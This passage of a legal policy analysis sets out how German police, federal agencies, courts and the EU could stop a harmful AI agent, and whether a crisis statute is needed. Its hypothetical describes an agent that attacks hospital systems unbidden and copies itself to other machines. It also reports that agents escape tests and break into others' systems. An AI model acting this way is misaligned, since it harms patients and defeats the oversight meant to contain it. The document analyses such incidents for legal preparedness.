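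If the government banned operators of critical facilities from buying access to a foreign model, the Bundestag could end the ban by a simple majority. The governing parties normally hold that majority, so a formal demand to end the ban is unlikely, but the power still gives their members something to bargain with. The Bundestag cannot use this power against an order in an individual case, but such an order lapses after six months unless the government puts the restriction into an ordinance, which the Bundestag can reject.

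Under the KI-MIG, parliament mostly receives reports. The chamber for police and court systems reports annually, and the government must evaluate the structure of supervision within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, and again within three years. The Bundestag cannot lift an order by the Bundesnetzagentur and could only change the statute, as far as EU law allows.

The European Parliament's influence depends on the type of act. It has no vote on an Article 93 request. The Commission must adopt a delegated act to change the computing threshold for models with systemic risk. Parliament can block that act by objecting within three months, or six if it asks for more time. It can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

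Parliament has much less control over implementing acts, such as the July 2026 regulation that introduced interim measures against models. It can tell the Commission that an implementing act exceeds the Commission's powers, but the Commission only has to reconsider the act and explain its decision. Parliament could also have sued, as it did over SAFE, but the deadline for direct actions against the July regulation passed in October. A developer that receives an interim order can still argue in its own case that the regulation is unlawful.

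Parliament's other powers are political. It can question commissioners, set up a committee of inquiry and refuse to approve the budget that pays for the AI Office. With two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members, it can force the whole Commission to resign, though it would be very unlikely to do this over one AI model.

### The Constitutional Court in a state of defence

After the Bundestag has voted for a state of defence, a company could still go to court over an order to close its data centre. Krieger writes that the courts have comprehensive control over what the state does in an emergency, and that the Constitutional Court could even review the decision that a state of defence exists.

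Under Article 115g of the Basic Law, nobody may impair the position of the Federal Constitutional Court or the work of its judges during a state of defence. The Joint Committee, the emergency parliament, may change the statute on the court only if the court itself considers the change necessary to keep working. The judges can then decide by a majority of those present, which would help if some of them could not travel to Karlsruhe.

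The court would probably examine the vote itself only lightly. Terms such as "armed attack" leave room for judgement, and according to Krieger the court can intervene only against abuse. It would therefore be unlikely to overrule the Bundestag on who was directing an AI agent, but it could object if the government had invented the attack.

Individual measures are easier to review. Krieger describes a 2004 British case in which the government had detained foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. The Law Lords accepted that there was an emergency but found the detentions disproportionate and discriminatory. German judges could accept that Germany was under attack and still ask why the government had closed a data centre hall with three hundred customers when it could have disconnected one server.

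Krieger also warns that judges may support the government uncritically when the state's existence is in danger, and that the government may ignore a ruling against it. Article 115g can keep the court working, but it can't prevent either problem.

### Who pays when the state gets it wrong?

If the Frankfurt police shut down a whole data-centre hall and later learn that the agent was running in Offenbach, those affected may be entitled to compensation. Hessian police law compensates people for damage from unlawful measures, even if no official was at fault. It also compensates bystanders whom the police lawfully called on for help. The courts treat people similarly if they seemed responsible for a danger but had not caused that impression. Compensation normally covers direct losses, and covers exceptional lost profits only in cases of hardship. A start-up that launched a harmful agent gets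 no compensation for the time it was offline.

A company can claim full damages, including lost profits, if an official intentionally or negligently broke a duty owed to it. The company must first have used the available legal remedies. If the Leipzig company never asked the court in Cologne for urgent relief, it may be unable to claim for losses that the court could have prevented.

Lawful measures can also require compensation if they demand a special sacrifice from a few people for everyone's benefit, a principle that goes back to Prussian law of 1794. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a hotel owner's claim over the pandemic closures of spring 2020 because the closures had affected a great many businesses and it was for parliament to decide on aid. A law that restricted all frontier models would be more like those closures than like the seizure of one company's server.

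The state may still have to pay compensation when parliament ends an activity it had encouraged. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Bundestag sped up the closure of nuclear power stations months after extending their lives. The Constitutional Court held in 2016 that this was not an expropriation, but that the law had to give the energy companies a fair remedy for some wasted investments and unused production rights. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. If Germany subsidised a training centre for frontier models and then banned its use, the owner would cite this ruling to seek compensation.

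Damages are harder to win from the EU. Under Article 340 TFEU, the EU must compensate for damage that its institutions cause, but the company has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it. An honest mistake about a difficult technical question would seldom be serious enough. If the Commission lawfully has a dangerous model withdrawn, the developer bears the loss.

Germany could be liable under the same kind of test for a national ban that violated EU law. The leading judgment, from 1996, concerned a French brewery that could not sell its beer in Germany because the beer did not meet German purity rules. The Court of Justice held that a member state can owe damages even when its parliament made the unlawful rule. The German courts later dismissed the claim because the brewery could not show that the unlawful part of the rules had caused its loss.

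### Who decides and who can intervene

| Measure | Who decides | Approval needed first | Review or repeal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to withdraw a model (Article 93 AI Act) | Commission | None | General Court, probably; an action does not suspend the request |
| Fine on a model provider | Commission | None | General Court, which can also change the amount |
| Ban on an AI system | Bundesnetzagentur | None | Administrative Court in Cologne; a challenge suspends the ban unless the agency orders immediate enforcement or a statute excludes suspension |
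| Order about AI in a regulated financial activity | BaFin | None | Administrative court; a challenge does not suspend the order |
| Urgent disconnection of a server | State police | None, but normally a judge's order to search the premises | Administrative court; a challenge does not suspend the order |
| Secret access to a private computer | BKA, once the new law is in force | Normally a court | Courts, when the owner learns of it |
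| Foreign trade order in an individual case | Economics Ministry | Agreement of the Foreign Office and the Finance Ministry | Administrative court; a challenge does not suspend the order |
| Foreign trade ordinance | Federal government | None from parliament | The Bundestag can demand repeal within four months; courts can also review it |
| German statute banning a model | Bundestag, with the Bundesrat taking part | Notification to the Commission, with an exception for urgent cases | Constitutional Court; any German court must disregard it if it violates EU law |
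| Suspension of ChatGPT under the DSA | Irish court | The court's own order, after a request from the Irish authority | Irish appeal courts |
| Emergency regulation under Article 122 TFEU | Council | A Commission proposal, but no vote in the European Parliament | EU courts; an action does not suspend the regulation |
| State of defence | Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent | A two-thirds majority in the Bundestag | Constitutional Court, for abuse; the Bundestag can end it with the Bundesrat's consent |

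## Is ordinary law fast enough, or is a crisis statute needed?

Whether ordinary law is fast enough depends on who has to act first. The Hessian police can have a server disconnected within minutes, while the Commission normally gives a developer two weeks just to comment.

In a hypothetical variant of the Frankfurt case, a start-up's AI agent begins locking the staff of four Hessian hospitals out of their patient records at 3 a.m. on a Tuesday. The start-up built the agent to sell appointment software, and nobody told it to attack anyone. The agent's program runs on servers that the start-up rents in Frankfurt. Before each step, the program queries an AI model for instructions. The model runs in the United States, on the computers of a company that sells access to it online. No court or authority has decided such a case, so the following account relies on the wording of the law as of early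 December 2026.

### From the first hour to the first month

The hospitals can disconnect their own networks immediately without permission. As soon as the Hessian police know which server the attack comes from, they can order the data-centre operator to unplug it under section 11 of the HSOG, the state's police statute. They can also seize the server under section 40, because the harm has already begun. An objection would not suspend an urgent police order, and at that hour the officers can probably search the building without a judge's order.

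The American company could also stop the agent by closing the start-up's account. The program in Frankfurt would keep running but would get no more answers from the model. The police can only ask the company to do this, since they cannot enforce an order in the United States. The company will probably agree, because few providers would want to delay over jurisdiction during an attack on hospitals by their model.

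Reports begin to reach federal authorities during the first day. Under section 32 of the BSI Act, hospitals above a certain size must send the BSI a first report within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, and a fuller one within 72 hours. They must also notify the data protection authority within 72 hours under the GDPR if the attack puts patients' data at risk. The BSI can then warn other hospitals, and under section 16 it can order telecoms companies to block or redirect the agent's traffic. The BKA can send technicians, but it cannot prohibit the server from operating because the new cyber-defence law is not yet in force.

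Over the rest of the week, the American company and the Commission deal with the model. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to the AI Office, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Both periods start when it learns that its model was involved. The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act and request a withdrawal under Article 93. In urgent cases, Article 94 lets it request the withdrawal before hearing the company.

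But one start-up's runaway agent would be a weak reason to take a model away from millions of other users. Requiring a better filter would be more proportionate, but the Commission can request safeguards only after an evaluation under Article 92, and that evaluation would probably take longer than a week.

German regulators can do less. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, the Hessian data protection commissioner can forbid the start-up from processing patients' data with its agent. The Bundesnetzagentur may have no rule to enforce, because using an agent to sell software is probably not a prohibited practice and the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027.

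By the end of the first month, mostly paperwork remains. The start-up generally has one month to challenge the police order. The police must return the server once the danger has passed, unless prosecutors need it as evidence. The hospitals must send the BSI a final report one month after the 72-hour report. If the Commission wants to fine the American company, that process has barely begun, since the company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. Under section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, the Economics Ministry might also be able to bar the start-up, for up to six months, from buying access to the model.

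### The same agent with a downloaded model

Now change one fact. Anyone can download the model's weights, and the start-up runs its own copy on the Frankfurt server.

The first hour hardly changes, because the police address their order to the data centre and do not need to know which model is running there. But the police order is now the only quick way to stop the agent, since no American company can close an account.

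The bigger difference between hosted and downloaded models comes later, when other copies of the agent have to be found. A company that hosts its own model can search its logs for other customers whose agents behave in the same way, wherever they are, and cut them all off the same afternoon. Nobody has such an overview of downloaded copies, so if the agent has copied itself to other machines, the police have to find each of them. A withdrawal under Article 93 would remove the download page but not the copies already downloaded. The developer might first learn of the incident from the news, and its deadline for reporting to the AI Office would start only then.

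This version of the case is likely to become more common. The European Commission writes in its July action plan that open models are catching up with the leading ones and that criminals will gain access to frontier capabilities over time.

### Which delays could a new power remove?

In both versions, a police order under ordinary law is enough to stop the Frankfurt server. A crisis statute would add nothing to that order, but it could help with some of the other steps.

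Nobody can order the American company within hours to close a single account. The German police have no authority in the United States, and the Commission's fast power covers only the whole model. A German statute would face the same limit as a German police order. An EU rule would work better, because the company already has duties under the AI Act and risks fines for breaking them.

There is a second gap if the agent attacks hospitals in six states, because no federal authority can direct all six police forces unless the situation meets the very high threshold of Article 91 of the Basic Law. The BKA's new powers will cover some such attacks, but perhaps not those that no human intended.

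The law also gives officials little room to act before an attack, because a laboratory report about what a model can do does not establish a concrete danger. A legislature could lower that threshold, but officials could then shut down companies that had harmed nobody.

Other delays have little to do with legal powers. The timetable assumed that the police knew which server to unplug, but at 3 a.m. the hospital staff could see only that their files would no longer open. Tracing the attack may take days, particularly if the agent works through hijacked computers.

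Stopping the attacker also does not repair the damage. In September 2020 criminals encrypted servers at the university hospital in Düsseldorf. They handed over the decryption key when the police told them they had hit a hospital, but the hospital still could not take emergency patients for almost two weeks. Even a perfectly effective order could hardly have achieved more.

Staffing is another limit. The AI Act requires member states to give their market surveillance authorities enough qualified staff. According to a Bundesrat paper published by the Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg (2025), the German states will very likely be unable to show that they meet this requirement. Because every state would have to build up the same expertise, the paper favours centralising enforcement at EU level, or at least at federal level. The KI-MIG nevertheless leaves much of the work to the states. The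 March bill put their annual costs at about €33 million, compared with €16 million for the federal government, according to the Bundestag's *Zuspruch für Bundesnetzagentur als KI-Marktüberwachungsbehörde* (2026). Giving these authorities more powers through a crisis statute would not supply the staff they need to test AI agents.

### The pandemic precedent

Germany's best-known crisis clause is in the Infection Protection Act. On 25 March 2020, the Bundestag passed the act that created the "epidemic situation of national scope" and found that such a situation existed, according to a paper by the liberal FDP-Fraktion (2020).

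The government first wanted to make this finding itself, according to an earlier draft on FragDenStaat, a freedom-of-information platform. The final version, quoted in a paper by the Bundestag's research service, gave the decision to the Bundestag and required it to revoke the finding once the conditions for it no longer existed.

The finding allowed the Health Ministry (Bundesgesundheitsministerium) to act by order or ordinance without the Bundesrat's consent, as the ministry explained in a bill later in 2020. Some of these ordinances could depart from statutes. The law professor Ferdinand Wollenschläger, an expert witness before the Bundestag in 2020, called this power especially controversial in constitutional law. An ordinance normally ranks below a statute, so a minister who can set aside parts of a statute comes close to legislating alone. But hospitals could not wait for parliament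 to amend every rule that hindered them. Even the FDP, then in opposition, accepted that spring 2020 had required a fast and pragmatic response.

The 2020 wording set no expiry date for the finding itself. By 2021, the finding expired after three months unless the Bundestag renewed it. The Bundestag extended it for the fourth time on 11 June 2021, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2021), and it lapsed that November, after twenty months. Automatic expiry forced the governing parties to vote again in public, but it did not keep the special powers brief.

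In April 2021 parliament instead wrote the restrictions into the statute itself. Under this "federal emergency brake", contact limits and night-time curfews applied automatically in any district where the seven-day rate of new infections exceeded 100 per 100,000 inhabitants for three days in a row. They ended once the rate had been below 100 for five consecutive working days, and the scheme expired on 30 June.

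The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the scheme in two orders of 19 November 2021, applying its usual standards despite the emergency. According to the headnotes of *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), such measures must meet the general standards for restrictions of fundamental rights "in every respect".

Those standards still left parliament considerable room. The Federal Constitutional Court said in *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions in the Fourth Act* (2021) that the legislature may rely on a tenable assessment of the available evidence where scientific knowledge is tentative and important interests are at stake. The judges noted that parliament had a public body, the Robert Koch Institute, to collect and evaluate infection data. They also counted the time limit of about two months and the local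 threshold in the scheme's favour.

The second order concerned schools, which had to close completely only above a higher threshold of 165. In *School closures were permissible on the basis of the information available* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court called the short duration essential. It added that the longer a danger lasts, the sounder the legislature's assessment must be, if better information can be obtained. The state must also take reasonable precautions in time, so that it can restrict people less.

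Both orders concerned restrictions that parliament had written itself. They do not settle whether a minister may depart from statutes, so a government that wanted such a power over AI companies could not rely on them.

### What an AI crisis statute could contain

The emergency brake had a trigger that anyone could check, because health offices were already counting infections. Nobody counts runaway AI agents in the same way. A usable trigger might be that the same attack disrupts critical facilities in at least three states within a day, and that the BSI considers an AI agent the probable cause. This trigger would apply whether or not a human intended the harm, which would remove the doubt about the BKA's new powers. "A serious danger from AI" would be too vague, because a government could interpret it to cover almost anything.

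The Bundestag would be the right body to make the finding, but it cannot meet immediately. German law already addresses this problem for urgent military missions abroad. Under a 2005 statute, the government may begin such a mission without approval, but it must ask the Bundestag for approval without delay and end the mission if the Bundestag refuses. An AI statute could similarly let the government act alone for 72 hours.

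Parliament would also have to choose one responsible authority. The BSI is the obvious candidate because it already receives the incident reports. The emergency brake rested on the federation's express power under the Basic Law to legislate on communicable diseases, but there is no such power for AI, and general police law belongs to the states. The federation could probably use its powers over telecommunications and economic affairs instead. The statute would then have to regulate what network operators, data centres and AI companies must do, rather than create a new federal police force.

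Prepared measures are the most convincing part of the idea. Chatham House, a think tank in London, argues that decision-makers need "off-the-shelf" arrangements because they have little time in a crisis and should not negotiate from scratch. It is writing about agreements between states, but the point applies equally when the police have to phone a company at night. A crisis statute could require data centres to name someone who can disconnect a customer at any hour, and AI companies to preserve logs and close an account on request. However, some of these duties would be more useful as permanent law, because if companies had to name a contact only after the Bundestag had voted, the police would not have the number when they needed it.

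The pandemic suggests that the statute should expire after a few weeks rather than three months, and perhaps that each renewal should require a larger majority. The statute would have to apply generally, since Article 19(1) of the Basic Law forbids laws that restrict fundamental rights in a single case only. It could require all data centres to isolate attacking agents, but a law written to shut down one German company's model would probably be unconstitutional.

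### The objections

Existing powers have hardly been tested. On 24 November Uuk still described the Commission as gathering information from the laboratories. The Bundesnetzagentur has had its powers since July, and the new cyber-defence powers are not yet available. Supporters of a crisis statute could reply that the first real test may be an attack on forty hospitals, and that authorities might learn only then that an Article 92 evaluation takes months. This is a good reason to rehearse the existing procedures now, and to create a new power only where a rehearsal shows that one is missing.

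A national statute that let a German authority order a whole model off the market would also conflict with the AI Act and, for providers based elsewhere in the EU, with the country-of-origin rule. A statute about attacks in progress is much less likely to conflict with EU law, because it could leave the assessment of models to the Commission. This suggests dividing the task. Germany could regulate what data centres and critical facilities do during an attack, and the EU could create an order that can be issued quickly against a provider's individual account.

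The risk of misuse depends mostly on what triggers the crisis powers and who controls that trigger. The governing parties normally have a majority in the Bundestag, so they could declare the crisis and extend it. Many people now get their news and advice from chatbots, so a government that could restrict chatbots in an "AI crisis" might be tempted to declare one shortly before an election. It might do so if a wave of false answers about a minister looked like an attack on democracy. A trigger tied to hospitals and power stations that have stopped working would leave much less room for such misuse.

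A crisis statute could even slow the police down. After parliament added a list of specific measures to the Infection Protection Act in November 2020, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages examined whether the list prevented authorities from using their more general powers. Likewise, if a statute allowed officials to disconnect AI agents after a finding by the Bundestag, a company could argue that disconnecting one without a finding was no longer lawful. Parliament would need to state expressly that the HSOG and similar laws continue to apply.

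The school decision is another reason to prepare, with or without a new statute. Since the summer of 2026, governments have known that agents can escape from tests and break into other people's systems. If Germany does nothing and later has to shut down half a data centre, the owners may argue that better monitoring would have allowed a milder measure. In September the German AI safety institute was still being set up and had no head, according to *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*. The institute may one day play the role for AI that the Robert Koch Institute played in the pandemic, but it depends on what developers choose to show it.

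### Proposals in Berlin and Brussels

By early December no federal ministry or parliamentary group appears to have published a draft AI crisis statute. The Greens' November motion comes closest. Besides the study of emergency shutdowns, it asks the federal government to work with the states on emergency plans for authorities, companies and critical facilities, according to the Bundestag. It also calls for mandatory reviews of serious incidents and for rules making providers and their managers liable. The motion is now before the committees, led by the digital committee. It contains no trigger or expiry date because it does not ask for special powers in a declared crisis.

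Konstantin von Notz, a deputy leader of the Greens' parliamentary group, had gone further in September. In a guest article with his office manager Jörn Pohl, he wrote that a moratorium on new AI applications was almost unavoidable, according to the agency report *Von Notz fordert Moratorium für neue KI-Anwendungen*. The report does not say who would impose it or under what law. A German moratorium on general-purpose models would face all the obstacles to a national ban, and von Notz and Pohl themselves want international rules and a body to monitor them.

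Karl Lauterbach, a Social Democrat who was health minister during part of the pandemic, also wants AI development to slow down. Deutschlandfunk's *Deutsche Politiker fordern internationale Regulierung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026) reports that he told a Cologne newspaper self-regulation by companies would not be enough. He called for safety rules, but neither report mentions a new version of the statute he administered as minister.

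The Commission has so far preferred plans and partnerships. Virkkunen told reporters in July that its action plan would not come with new legislation (The Record, *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*). The plan promises non-binding guidance by the end of 2026, including contingency measures for one kind of AI crisis, in which a company or a foreign government cuts Europeans off from a model they need for cyber defence. In September von der Leyen announced joint work with Canada, Britain and others on model testing and early warning (Help Net Security, *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*, 2026). Early warning would address the detection problem in the Frankfurt case better than most new powers could.

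### Wildberger's international authority

Digital minister Karsten Wildberger has proposed a global supervisory authority for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He told the Süddeutsche Zeitung in September that it would need its own technical capabilities to keep up with developments, and that only an agreement between the United States and China could ultimately solve the problem. If agents escape from a protected environment or start to cooperate with each other, he said, "we are not yet technically able to really control that". On this view, a German crisis statute would let officials order controls on such agents that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

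According to Hahn, Wildberger has in mind common safety standards, testing requirements and a duty to report serious incidents. The comparison with nuclear energy is limited because IAEA inspectors can visit a reactor and account for its uranium, and they deal with governments, whereas private companies develop AI as software. Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt an der Oder, told Hahn that such an institution would normally have no directly enforceable powers over companies and would depend on companies and states to cooperate. Christian Djeffal of the Technical University of Munich likes the idea but warned that it would produce only "paper tigers" unless the United States and China saw a benefit in it. Both think national safety institutes could share what they learn about incidents and countermeasures, which would be possible without a treaty.

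Canada has proposed a different body, a Technology Stability Board for AI, and the signatories of the open letter to the European Council want the EU to support it, according to Uuk. No such board or agency would shut down a server in Frankfurt, and Hacker expects binding rules to remain a matter for states and the EU. But if the same agent had attacked a clinic in Toronto on Monday, the Hessian police might have received a description of the agent through an international reporting system before 3 a.m. on Tuesday.
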